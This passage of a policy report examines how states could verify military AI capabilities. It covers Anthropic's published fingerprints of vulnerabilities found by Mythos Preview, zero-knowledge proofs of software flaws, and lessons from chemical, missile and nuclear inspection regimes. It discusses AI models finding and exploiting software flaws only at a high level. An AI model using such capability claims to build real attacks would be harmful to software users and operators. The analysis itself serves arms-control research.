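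The weak point of a demonstrated attack is the realism of its target. A verifier would learn most from an attack on a copy of its own defences, which it can't safely supply. Success against an ordinary office network may not show what the system could do to a radar station. Bruce Schneier and David Lie point out in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that language models do best on software resembling their training data, such as popular browsers, and are probably weakest on industrial controls and older embedded systems. Much military software is more like those controls and embedded systems than like a browser.

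### Publishing a fingerprint first

A prover can also publish a commitment to a result now and reveal the result once it is harmless. Anthropic did this when it announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. More than 99 percent of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched, so describing them would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues instead published fingerprints of 15 documents, each a report of a flaw or a working attack. The targets included web browsers, a smartphone's lock screen and cryptographic software. Anthropic promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers.

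When Anthropic published the fingerprints on 7 April, they proved nothing about Mythos Preview, because the files behind them "could be empty", as Carlini and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote. Once Anthropic releases a file, anyone can check it against its fingerprint and try the attack on an old copy of the software. A match and a working attack would prove that Anthropic had the attack by 7 April, but not that the model found the flaw, since an employee might have found it or the company might have bought it.

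The 15 successes also don't show how often the model fails. Carlini and colleagues give some of the totals. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD during about a thousand runs, which cost just under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. In another exercise, it chose 40 known Linux flaws from a list of 100 and wrote working attacks for more than half. The researchers then described the two attacks they thought best showed its abilities. These details are useful, but readers have to take Anthropic's word for them because the fingerprints don't cover the failed runs.

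Schneier and Lie called the announcement a "highlight reel" and complained that nobody outside Anthropic knew how many false alarms the model raised. They also noted that the security company Aisle had reproduced many of the published examples with smaller, public models, so even genuine finds might not show that Mythos Preview was exceptional. Anthropic has since answered part of the complaint. By November, outside firms it engaged had reviewed 6,376 findings from its various models and confirmed 94.2 percent. But the models had produced 37,966 candidates, and Anthropic gives priority to the more serious ones, so the reviewed findings are not a random sample.

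Anthropic now keeps a public ledger, which listed 7,349 fingerprints in November. According to its *About this dashboard* (2026), the company never removes a fingerprint, and withdrawn ones stay visible but are marked. Any military version would need the same rule, because otherwise a state could commit to many claims and reveal only those that turned out well.

Two other features of the ledger would not satisfy a rival. The commitment dates come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or listed the fingerprint, so a verifier should count only from the day it received the fingerprint. Whoever makes a commitment can also refuse to reveal the finding behind it. Three weeks after the ledger appeared, Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck counted ten findings that Anthropic had not revealed although its 90-day deadline had passed. His *Observations on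 Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* also reports flaws that maintainers seemed to have patched before Anthropic reported them, so a working attack doesn't prove that its owner found the flaw first.

The method might suit targeting software better than it suits cyber attacks. Suppose a state claims that its AI can find a rival's mobile launchers. Every day for a month, it publishes a commitment to a list of at most 20 locations. Six months later, when the launchers have moved, the rival picks five days at random, and the state opens those lists. The rival knows where its launchers were and can count the hits. Random selection prevents the state from showing only its best days, and the limit of 20 stops it from listing every forest clearing. The lists might still have come from a spy in the missile force. The opened lists would also show the rival which launchers the software had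 missed, and so which hiding places work.

### Proving a flaw in zero knowledge

A zero-knowledge proof can convince the rival immediately, without the wait that a commitment requires, and the prover never has to reveal the attack. *Cheesecloth* (Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that produces such proofs for software flaws. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded the work.

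The program under attack is public. The secret is an input, such as a malformed image file, that makes the program do something forbidden, like writing outside the memory set aside for it. The prover runs the program on this input and records every step. Cheesecloth turns the program's rules into a very large set of equations, which the record satisfies only if each step follows correctly from the one before and the forbidden event happens. The prover then shows in zero knowledge that it has a record satisfying all the equations. The verifier learns which program is flawed, the general type of flaw, and an upper limit on the number of steps.

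Cuéllar and colleagues tested the tool on three flaws that were already public and fixed. The largest was Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the software that protects much internet traffic. Their proof showed that a server running the flawed version would leak one user's password to another, but did not reveal which part of the program was at fault.

| Program | Size (instructions) | Steps in the attack | Time for the proof | Data exchanged |
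|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRIT, an image converter | 3,000 | 5,000 | 3 min 40 s | 845 MB |
| FFmpeg, a video tool | 24,000 | 79,000 | 1 h 22 min | 19 GB |
| OpenSSL | 340,000 | 1.3 million | 36 h 45 min | 460 GB |

The OpenSSL proof covered about ten steps a second on a machine with 128 processor cores, whereas an ordinary processor would run all 1.3 million steps in about a thousandth of a second. In 2023, the method was therefore practical for attacks that finish almost at once but far too slow for those that need minutes of computing.

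In March 2026, Google used a zero-knowledge proof to show that it had a secret design without revealing it (Babbush and Neven, 2026, *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*). The design was a way for a future quantum computer to break the cryptography behind most cryptocurrencies with about a twentieth of the hardware that earlier designs required. Less than three weeks later, the security firm Trail of Bits forged a proof that it had an even better design. *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (Trail of Bits, 2026) attributes the forgery to errors in Google's checking software, which Google has since corrected. Google's own result still stands. But a rival that receives such a proof about a weapon has to either trust the checking software or examine it as carefully as it would have examined the weapon.

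The secret lasted two months before a French researcher, André Schrottenloher, worked out a comparable design from the Google team's earlier papers. Craig Gidney, who found the original improvement, had expected this. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026), he argues that announcing a hidden solution draws people to the problem, and that knowing a solution exists can be enough to find it. Thieves and spies can also learn from a proof whom to target. The risk is greater for a flaw in military software, because the proof identifies the faulty program and the rival can use its own AI to search it.

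A proof that the prover knows one flaw doesn't show who found it, how long that took, or how many other programs the system failed to break. The verifier could learn more by combining the proof with a staged demonstration. A neutral body would write a hundred small programs with hidden flaws, the verifier would pick 20 at random, and the prover would have a day to return its proofs, which would keep the attacks secret. The prover could not have bought the flaws in advance, and the number of proofs would indicate how reliable its system was.

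### What costly signals can convey

A rival can also learn from what a state is willing to give up. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Imbrie, Daniels and Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies the idea of costly signals to AI. A state can make a public promise that would be embarrassing to break, spend money at the outset, take on a continuing expense such as regular monitoring, or accept an initial expense that it can recover over time. Such signals are mostly evidence of intentions. A government that pays for years of monitoring probably means to keep its promise, but its rival learns little about how good the government's AI is.

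Revealing a valuable software flaw is an exception. A state with only one way into a rival's network will hesitate to give it up, while a state with 50 loses little, so revealing one suggests that the state has others. A state might reveal its only flaw as a bluff, but it would struggle to reveal a new one every month.

Outsiders may misjudge how much a sender gives up to make a signal. Anthropic gave up sales by withholding Mythos Preview, and Schneier and Lie accept this as evidence that the company was serious, but the decision also brought publicity that may have been worth a good deal. An impressive display also may not reflect real strength. Holmes recalls that Soviet warships carried their missiles and antennae on deck and looked more formidable than American ships, whose better weapons were hidden inside the hull. Some displays are meant to mislead. Mahnken notes in *Selective Disclosure*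 that a state may reveal part of a capability so that its rivals spend money defending against something they only partly understand.

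## Letting inspectors into military sites under agreed limits

Inspectors have worked at secret military sites for decades without learning most of the sites' secrets. They use managed access, which means inspecting under agreed limits, with sensitive items covered or left out. The fullest rules are in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997 and bans making, keeping and using chemical weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, worked out other methods for counting missiles without studying them. These methods suit physical objects better than software.

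### A chemical inspection from declaration to report

The convention's inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. The convention sorts the most worrying chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains substances with almost no peaceful use, such as the nerve agent sarin, and a state may hold no more than one tonne of them in total, for research, medicine or protection.

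An inspection starts from a declaration. Each year, a government must declare every factory that handles more than a set amount of a Schedule 2 chemical (1 kilogram, 100 kilograms or 1 tonne, depending on the substance). The entry gives the address, the building, the production capacity and the purpose of the chemical, so inspectors arrive with specific claims to check.

For ordinary chemical plants that make none of the listed substances, a computer picks sites at random, with some weighting for geography and for what the inspectors already know. The host gets at least 120 hours' notice, and the visit lasts no more than 24 hours unless both sides agree to extend it. A country has to accept at most 20 inspections a year of its lower-risk plants, or three plus 5 percent of the number of such plants, whichever is lower. A country with 100 of these plants has to accept at most eight a year.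 In a country with 1,000, 20 inspections a year would reach the average plant about once in 50 years.

When the inspectors arrive, the host tells them which equipment, documents and areas it considers sensitive and unrelated to chemical weapons. The host may clear papers from offices, cover displays and equipment, log off computers and switch off instruments that show data. If a site has too many sensitive buildings to open, the inspectors can choose a certain number to inspect, and they can choose rooms within a building the same way. In exceptional cases the host may admit only individual inspectors to part of a site.

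A host must make every reasonable effort to show that anything it covers is unrelated to the suspected violation. It might lift one corner of the cover, or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. A tarpaulin over a radar set hides how the radar works, but an inspector can still see that the shape underneath is not a chemical reactor and that no pipes run to it. When another state has demanded the inspection, the inspectors also report how much access they had, so excessive covering goes on record.

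Samples are harder to protect, because a full analysis might reveal a company's recipe or the composition of a rocket fuel. The inspectors' instrument separates a sample into its chemicals, breaks each one into fragments and measures their masses, which form a pattern typical of that chemical. Software then compares these patterns with those in a library. In "blinded" mode, it displays only the matches, so an inspector can learn that a flask contained no sarin without identifying its contents. The convention lets a host restrict the analysis to listed chemicals and their breakdown products.

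The restriction also hides any poison not on the convention's three schedules. In February 2026 five European governments concluded that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had been poisoned with the toxin epibatidine. It is more toxic than the nerve agent VX, according to OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). Using any toxin to kill people breaks the convention, but epibatidine is not on the schedules, so an analysis restricted to them would not report it.

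By July 2023 the convention's members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles. These totalled 72,304 tonnes, all but 1,811 of them in the most dangerous category, according to figures from NACWC, India's national authority for the convention. The OPCW carried out 2,053 inspections at the destruction sites. Fourteen countries had declared 97 production facilities. They destroyed 74 and converted the other 23 to peaceful uses. Inspectors made their 3,000th visit to a chemical industry site in August 2015, according to the OPCW (2015), and the budget for 2027 provides for another 241, according to the UK government's *Statement to the 30th session of the Conference of States Parties*. These numbers are good evidence that armies and companies can tolerate managed access, but weaker evidence that it detects cheating, because nearly all the visits were to places that governments had chosen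 to declare.

### The inspection that no state has demanded

The convention provides for challenge inspections of undeclared sites. Any member can demand one at any site in another member's territory, and the accused state may not refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council, a committee of 41 member states, can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. The accuser must give the site's location and the reasons for its suspicion. It may send an observer, but none of the inspectors may come from either country.

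| Deadline | What happens |
|---|---|
| At least 12 hours before the team reaches the country | The host learns which site the team will inspect. |
| 12 hours after arrival | The host starts recording every vehicle that leaves the site. |
| 36 hours after arrival | The host has brought the team to the edge of the site. |
| 108 hours after arrival | The host lets the team in, under managed access. |
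| 84 hours after the inspection begins | The inspection ends, unless the host agrees to extend it. |

The host may therefore have five days between learning the location and admitting inspectors. Inspectors at the exits can check lorries but may not search people or private cars. This delay is acceptable when inspecting a nerve agent plant, which is hard to dismantle in five days and leaves residues in drains and soil. But a technician could wipe a server in an afternoon or carry its drives out in a jacket pocket.

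No state has demanded a challenge inspection. According to a study by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, the United States publicly accused Iran of violating the convention but never asked for one. One deterrent is that inspectors might find nothing. Suppose a government is 80 percent sure that a site hides weapons, and inspectors would have a 50 percent chance of finding them if they were there. After a failed search, the government should still be 67 percent sure, but everyone else will hear that the inspectors found nothing. The accuser may also have to expose a spy to explain its suspicion, and the accused can demand an inspection in return.

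Governments have preferred to invite inspectors onto their own territory. Ukraine has received three technical visits, which confirmed a riot control agent in battlefield samples. The OPCW has received no sufficiently substantiated request for further action on alleged chemical attacks in Sudan's civil war, and its staff have no authority to act on their own initiative. The study from the Center for Nonproliferation Studies also reports a fear that a right nobody uses will lose credibility. An agreement on military AI that relied on one government accusing another would probably meet the same reluctance.

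### What Syria left out

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack on the town of Ghouta killed hundreds of people. It declared chemical weapons at 26 locations, according to the Associated Press (2026), and inspectors oversaw the destruction of what it had declared. But they soon found discrepancies in the declaration. By March 2026 they had identified 26 problems with Syria's declarations and resolved seven. More than 100 locations may have been involved in the weapons programme.

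For ten years, inspectors could tell that something was missing but not where it was. That changed after Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024. The new authorities opened sites, made former weapons experts available and handed over tens of thousands of pages of documents. In May 2026 inspectors found undeclared munitions, including rockets of the type used at Ghouta, according to the United Nations' *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. Syria later found another production facility, and inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, ThePrint reported. In November the head of the OPCW praised Syria's cooperation, according to the Syrian state news agency's Ibrahim (2026), in *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*.

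Inspectors lost evidence in Syria even though the host government was helpful. In August 2025, former weapons experts told them about 75 undeclared gas cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. The area was too dangerous to visit, so the OPCW asked the Syrian authorities to guard the cylinders where they were. When its team arrived on 27 January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Officials said the next day that someone had removed them on 24 December and that they had reportedly been destroyed at a scrapyard. The inspectors found parts there that may have come from the cylinders.

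Chemical residue made up for some of this. A sample that inspectors took at an undeclared site in Syria in August 2025, eight months after Assad fell, still contained a chemical warfare agent and its breakdown products. A deleted AI model would leave no comparable physical trace, so inspectors looking for one would depend even more on documents and former employees. In Syria, these became available only after the government that had hidden the weapons was gone.

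### Watching the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. A plant at Votkinsk in Russia had assembled one of the banned missiles, the SS-20, and kept making the SS-25, a permitted missile with a very similar first stage. From 1988, up to 30 American inspectors lived beside the plant and watched its gate day and night. Soviet inspectors did the same at a rocket motor plant in Magna, Utah.

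The American inspectors had no right to enter the factory. They could ignore any vehicle too small to carry a missile, and they measured the larger loads. An X-ray machine showed them the size of the missile stage inside a closed canister but little of its design. They could also look inside up to eight canisters a year. The treaty allowed this monitoring for 13 years.

Inspecting at a factory gate works well when the product is too big to smuggle out and the banned version has different dimensions from the permitted one, but it covers only the factory the inspectors are watching. Russia developed a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, after inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty had ended, and American intelligence agencies detected it by other means. The United States withdrew from the treaty over the missile in 2019.

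Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reviewed the record of treaties on nuclear proliferation, missile limits and nuclear tests. The strongest verification system for each type of treaty had no known major failure. But under an earlier system for civilian nuclear sites, which concentrated on declared facilities, inspectors repeatedly missed undeclared ones, much as chemical weapons inspectors did in Syria. The stronger systems may also have worked slightly less well than their record suggests, because it leaves out violations that nobody detected.

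### New START's serial numbers, covers and quota

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, came into force in 2011. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 launchers, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Each warhead on a missile counted as one. Each bomber also counted as one, however many bombs it could carry, because bombers normally have none on board to count. The bomber rule understated both arsenals, but it left little to argue about. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) consider simple, clear lines of this kind essential to effective agreements.

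Every missile and bomber had a unique identifier, a serial number that its owner reported to the other side. The two governments exchanged full lists twice a year and notified each other when a weapon moved. An inspector at a base could read a missile's number and check whether it was listed there. A missile with no number, or with one listed elsewhere, would have been evidence of cheating.

Each side could make 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at places such as storage depots, and the two countries carried out 328 in total. Neither government had to justify a visit, so nobody treated one as an accusation. At a missile base, the host first stated how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then chose one missile, and the host opened its front section, keeping the warheads covered. The inspectors could count the shapes under the covers without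 seeing the warheads. If the host said an object was not a warhead, the inspectors could check it for radiation.

This sampling was good at catching large violations. If a state had secretly put extra warheads on a fifth of its missiles, ten inspections of one randomly chosen missile each would have had an 89 percent chance of finding at least one overloaded missile. If it had overloaded only one missile in 50, the chance would have been 18 percent. That lower chance was acceptable because a few extra warheads would hardly have changed the balance between arsenals of 1,550 warheads. The same reasoning fails for software because a state can make any number of copies from a single hidden one.

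Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. When Russia suspended its participation in 2023, it also stopped sending data, notifications and telemetry (flight data from missile tests), and the United States responded in kind, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. The treaty's expiry on 5 February 2026 ended the legal limits on the weapons and the right to inspect, which neither side had used for almost six years.

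Nothing has replaced New START. Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) reported in February that there were no active negotiations on new limits. According to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), Russia had offered to keep the old limits for a time, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. Blinova's *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (2026), written for the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin agreed at Shenzhen in November on the need to reduce nuclear risks. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, nevertheless saw no grounds to speak of a renewed dialogue on nuclear arms control, according to Lenta.ru's *Рябков оценил возможность продолжения переговоров по ядерному разоружению* (2026).

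### The same methods in a server hall and a drone factory

The table applies each method to two places where a verifier of military AI might want to go.

| Method | Military server hall | Drone factory |
|---|---|---|
| Covering equipment and logging off computers | Hides the very thing the verifier came to check. | Works for counting drones. Covers can hide the sensors and the production machinery. |
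| Random choice of rooms | Gives a fair sample of the machines, but the owner can move the work to another hall over the network. | Works for finding undeclared assembly lines, which are slow to move. |
| Analysis that reports only listed items | A program could search for banned files and report only matches. A slightly altered file would escape. | The same program could check drones before they leave, with the same weakness. |
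| Monitoring the gate | Can count chips going in and out. A model can leave by cable. | Can count large drones. A small one fits in a car boot, and its appearance says nothing about its software. |
| Serial numbers | Suit chips, which are expensive and mostly stay put. | Suit airframes. New software can change what a drone does while its number stays the same. |
| Yearly quota of visits | Suits a few dozen large sites, and a visit implies no accusation. | Too few visits to sample an output that may run to millions. |

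Chemical inspectors can let a host log off its computers because the evidence they want is in pipes and tanks. In a server hall the evidence is in the computers, so an inspector who allowed this could observe little except the number of machines and their cabling, cooling and electricity use.

Electricity use alone does not show whether a site is training AI. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that training the language model BLOOM took about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, a steady load of 150 kilowatts. A climate simulation or a financial model can produce a similar load. Programs that also use data on network traffic and chip activity have recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy, but only where the owner was cooperating, and nobody has systematically tested them against an owner who disguises the work. Even a perfect program would show only that the machines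 were training a model, not whether the model was meant to choose targets or translate documents.

Baker is more hopeful about inspecting large data centres, provided engineers first develop ways to check AI chips without exposing the data on them. States have accepted comparable intrusions before. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were, and nearly all countries have disclosed their civilian nuclear sites. Data centre inspections would resemble missile inspections, since inspectors would count chips, read serial numbers and make sure that nobody had tampered with the equipment that checks what they cannot see.

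Most of the equipment is not ready yet. Ansari finds that the mechanisms most useful for verifying a treaty are also the least mature. He cites an estimate that one of them, a meter on the chip that counts its calculations, would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to be in enough chips. Baker's argument also covers only AI trained on thousands of specialised chips, which leaves out small targeting programs.

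### Why biological weapons have no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons but has no system for checking that members comply. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, much of it inside institutes that looked civilian. From 1995 the members negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations, randomly chosen visits and investigations of suspicious sites. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, and the talks collapsed.

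The United States argued that the protocol's inspections would not catch violators and would expose its defensive research and the trade secrets of American drug companies. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, useful inspections would have required more access than the United States could safely give. Supporters of the protocol replied that it would at least make cheating harder, and that chemical companies already protected their secrets through managed access.

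Inspectors have less to find in a biological weapons programme than in a chemical one. A chemical arsenal weighs tonnes, and making one takes large amounts of ingredients that inspectors can track. Microbes multiply, so a state can keep one vial in a freezer and grow a dangerous quantity within days, in the same kind of fermenter that makes vaccines. It can then sterilise the equipment with steam. In a secret test called Project Bacchus, a Pentagon agency built a small germ plant in Nevada around 1999 with equipment from ordinary suppliers and produced harmless bacteria similar to anthrax. The New York Times revealed the project in September 2001. The project supports the American claim that such plants are hard to detect, but it also suggests one reason the United States might not have wanted inspectors to visit.

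Weapons software is more like a microbe than a missile because a single copy can be used to make many more. But training the largest AI models takes buildings full of chips, which have no close equivalent in biology.

In September 2025 Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He did not explain what data the system would examine or who would run it. AI could compare scientific papers, equipment purchases and satellite images far faster than human analysts, and might flag a laboratory that buys more fermenters than its published work requires. But the system would have data from inside that laboratory only if the government allowed access, and the convention's proposed verification protocol failed in 2001 largely over that kind of access. Someone would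 also have to visit the laboratory to check the suspicion, and the convention still has no inspectors.

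## Comparing secret objects without revealing them

Managed access lets a host cover whatever inspectors don't need to see, but it doesn't help when the secret object is what they came to check. If a treaty limited nuclear warheads themselves, inspectors would have to confirm that the object in a sealed container was a warhead, even though almost everything about its design is secret. Physicists have worked on this problem since the late 1980s. Their most advanced methods can show an inspector that two hidden objects match while revealing little or nothing else about either.

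### Counting warheads from outside a canister

American negotiators of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty feared that a canister for the permitted SS-25 missile might hide a banned SS-20. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one. The plutonium in the warheads constantly gives off neutrons, which pass through a canister wall, so inspectors could tell the missiles apart from outside with a neutron detector.

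They first needed to know what readings to expect. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, an American team measured both missiles at Soviet bases in the summer of 1989, and its Soviet escorts confirmed the results. Later inspectors measured only the outside of each canister while the host watched. A missile passed if its reading was within 50 percent of the benchmark, and otherwise the host had to open the canister. The inspectors could also have one randomly chosen canister opened, whatever its reading.

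A margin of 50 percent was good enough because three warheads should give off roughly three times as many neutrons as one. The crude measurement also protected the host, since a neutron count reveals little about how a warhead works. A cheating host might have shielded two of an SS-20's three warheads, but the random opening made that risky.

Inspectors later used the same equipment under New START to confirm that objects the host called non-nuclear were in fact non-nuclear. When American engineers built a replacement for the ageing detectors, Russia examined it for 30 days before approving it, according to Sandia Lab News' *New radiation detectors developed at Sandia used for New START inspections*. A rival can check a device that only counts neutrons far more easily than it can check a modern computer.

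A neutron count can't prove that an object is a real warhead, because a plain lump of plutonium also gives off neutrons. Inspectors who wanted to confirm that a state was dismantling real warheads would need a more detailed measurement, which would also reveal more of the design.

### Information barriers

The gamma rays from a warhead can reveal which isotopes (variants of an element that differ in weight) it contains, how much of each there is, and partly how they are arranged. An information barrier is equipment that measures something secret and displays only an agreed answer, such as pass or fail.

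Through the Trilateral Initiative, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) tried between 1996 and 2002 to develop a way for the agency to monitor plutonium from nuclear weapons while it was still in secret shapes. Shea, who ran the agency's office for the project, explains in *The Trilateral Initiative* that the parties chose not to verify whether an object was a warhead, partly because they would have needed a template, a reference warhead that everyone accepted as genuine.

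The parties instead chose three attributes to check. The object had to contain plutonium, it had to have at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240 (as weapons plutonium does), and the plutonium had to weigh more than an agreed minimum. Fixing the minimum in advance mattered because an inspector who could keep changing it would need only about ten yes-or-no answers to narrow the weight to a thousandth of the original range.

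*Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001), by American, Russian and IAEA experts, describes a system that would measure classified plutonium but show inspectors only a yes or a no. The detectors and computers would sit in shielded cabinets. The computers would have no hard drives and would hold secret data only in memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. If anyone broke into the system during a secret measurement, a separate device would cut the power.

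The system also had an open mode, in which inspectors could see all the data from unclassified samples. The electronics that enforced secrecy were separate from those that made the measurement, so the measuring equipment should have behaved the same way in open and secure modes. But two American prototypes developed intermittent faults that appeared only in secure mode, when nobody could see diagnostic information. The engineers spent a long time looking for the causes. An inspector at a foreign weapons site would have had trouble telling such a fault from sabotage.

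### Why neither side trusted the electronics

An information barrier has to satisfy two parties who suspect each other. The host needs to check that the inspector hasn't hidden a component that records the secret data, which nuclear specialists call certification. The inspector needs to check that the host hasn't hidden a switch that makes every object pass, which they call authentication. The two checks conflict, because an inspector who takes the machine home to look for a hidden switch might also recover secrets from it, while an inspector who leaves it with the host can't be sure what the machine did.

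*Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) concludes that thirty years of research had not produced a barrier that satisfied both sides. The Trilateral Initiative's own working group reported no technical problem that would stop the agency from monitoring the plutonium. But it had chosen an easier task than identifying warheads, and the three parties never put the system into use. The Bush and Putin governments were less interested than their predecessors, and the project ended in 2002.

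Britain and Norway tried designing a barrier together, so that neither would have to accept the other's machine. Their paper *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) describes a battery-powered device that checks whether plutonium is weapons grade. The team tested it on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012. They wrote the software twice, once in an ordinary programming language and once in one much closer to the processor's own instructions, to learn which version was easier to check. Eight years after the work began, they still described the device as a research tool.

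In a 2010 exercise, Norwegians played inspectors from the fictional country of Luvania at a British nuclear weapons site. Their hosts refused to explain how the warhead container was built or to hand over plans of the building. The inspectors couldn't rule out that something in the container or the room would fool their detector, and better electronics would not have solved that problem. As a result, they never settled on a way to use the detector.

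Kütt and Glaser built their own barrier from an Apple IIe, a home computer of the early 1980s. Its processor has 4,237 transistors, compared with billions in a modern one, and hobbyists have mapped its entire circuit. The chip's designers in the 1970s could not have planned to sabotage a warhead inspection that no government had yet proposed. The computer could detect subtle differences between radioactive sources in two to three minutes. But somebody still has to check the software and the newer circuit boards that connect the computer to the detector.

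### A measurement that never records the secret

In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a zero-knowledge test for warheads. The inspector would never measure the secret, so there would be no secret measurement to guard. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) built a small version at Princeton, described in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*.

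A beam of neutrons passes through the object and reaches a row of detectors behind it. Thick or dense parts block more neutrons, so the detectors record a rough picture, like an X-ray. Each detector is a glass tube of gel containing tiny droplets of liquid. A neutron can make a droplet boil into a bubble that stays in place. Anyone can count the bubbles afterwards, and the tube has no electronics to tamper with.

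Before the inspection, the host preloads each tube with as many bubbles as a genuine warhead would prevent the beam from producing there. Suppose the beam would produce 1,000 bubbles in each tube with nothing in the way, but only 300 behind a thick part of the warhead and 800 behind a thin part. The host puts 700 bubbles in the first tube and 200 in the second, so both contain about 1,000 after the test. A genuine warhead therefore produces about the same count in every tube, as if the beam had passed through empty air.

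The random variation in the counts must not reveal anything either. A count that averages 300 typically varies by about 17, and one that averages 800 by about 28. If the host preloaded exactly 700 and exactly 200 bubbles, an inspector who saw many tests could work out the secret from how much the totals varied. The host therefore preloads the tubes with neutrons, so that the preload varies at random too. The variance of such a count equals its average, and the variances of independent counts add, so both totals have a variance of 1,000 and typically vary by about 32.

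The test counts as zero-knowledge because the inspector could have produced the same numbers on her own computer without any warhead. This protects only a host who follows the rules. If an object does not match its preload, the bubbles show the difference and may reveal part of the design. That should discourage cheating, but an honest host who made a mistake would also reveal some information.

### The odds of getting away with a fake

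A dishonest host could preload a set of tubes to match a fake warhead, and the fake would then produce a flat result. The protocol prevents this by having the host prepare the tubes in private before the inspector randomly assigns a set to each object. There are *n* sets for *n* objects, one of which is a reference warhead that the inspector already accepts as genuine.

If the host has made one fake and one set of tubes to match it, the chance that they end up together is 1/*n*. Otherwise the fake gets tubes meant for a genuine warhead, and a genuine warhead gets the tubes meant for the fake. Let β be the highest chance that such a mismatch goes unnoticed. The host's chance of escaping detection is then at most

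1/*n* + β(1 − 1/*n*)

With ten objects and β = 0.1, this is 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.19. If the inspector repeats the test with new tubes and a new random assignment each time, the host's chance of passing three independent rounds is 0.19³, or about 0.007.

The odds are the same if all nine objects other than the reference are fakes, because the host then needs the inspector to assign its one genuine set of tubes to the reference. A host willing to accept a 19 percent chance of escaping detection might as well fake all nine. Faking five would lower that chance to about 10 percent, because the inspector could assign the five fake sets among the ten objects in 252 ways, and only one would match every fake set to a fake object.

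These figures depend on β, which is an assumption about physics. Philippe and colleagues assume that any significantly different object will look different from at least one angle and at one neutron energy. If the inspector chose three angles from which the fake looked genuine, the chance of missing it in all three rounds would be much higher than 0.007. Repeating the test also makes false alarms more likely. If a genuine warhead failed 5 percent of tests by chance, it would fail at least one of three about 14 percent of the time, so the two sides would need to agree in advance on when to retest.

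### Aluminium and steel cubes

Philippe and colleagues made a stand-in for a warhead from two-inch cubes of aluminium and steel, which they hid under an aluminium hood. They used neutrons with an energy of 14 million electronvolts, which penetrate metal well, and placed seven bubble detectors behind the object. They tested one object identical to the reference and four fakes, each ten times, and added up the counts. A perfect match should have left about 1,191 bubbles in every detector.

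Each object's score was the sum, across seven detectors, of the squared difference between the actual and expected counts divided by the expected variance. A genuine object should score about 7.

| Object under the hood | Score | Chance that a genuine object would score at least this high |
|---|---|---|
| Identical to the reference | 6.6 | 47 percent |
| Cubes swapped from left to right | 453 | Less than 1 in 10 million billion |
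| One steel cube added | 133 | Less than 1 in 10 million billion |
| One steel cube removed | 88 | About 3 in 10 million billion |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 17.9 | 1.3 percent |

The test clearly exposed three of the fakes, but the last was borderline. It would have passed if the two sides had agreed to reject an object only when a genuine one had less than a 1 percent chance of scoring as high. Philippe and colleagues suggest a stricter criterion or repeated tests for a result like this.

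The experiment used one angle, one neutron energy and no uranium or plutonium, so it demonstrated the principle rather than a system ready for warheads. It also had more random variation than the ideal version. Some of this came from the host's picture of the reference object, which needs to be very precise because an error in it would affect every preload and could leak information over many inspections.

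### Telling one isotope from another

Neutrons at 14 MeV pass through different isotopes of the same element in much the same way. A host might therefore replace weapons-grade plutonium with the less valuable plutonium from power reactors and still pass the test. To tell isotopes apart, groups at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) used resonances, which are energies at which an isotope absorbs radiation strongly and which differ from one isotope to another.

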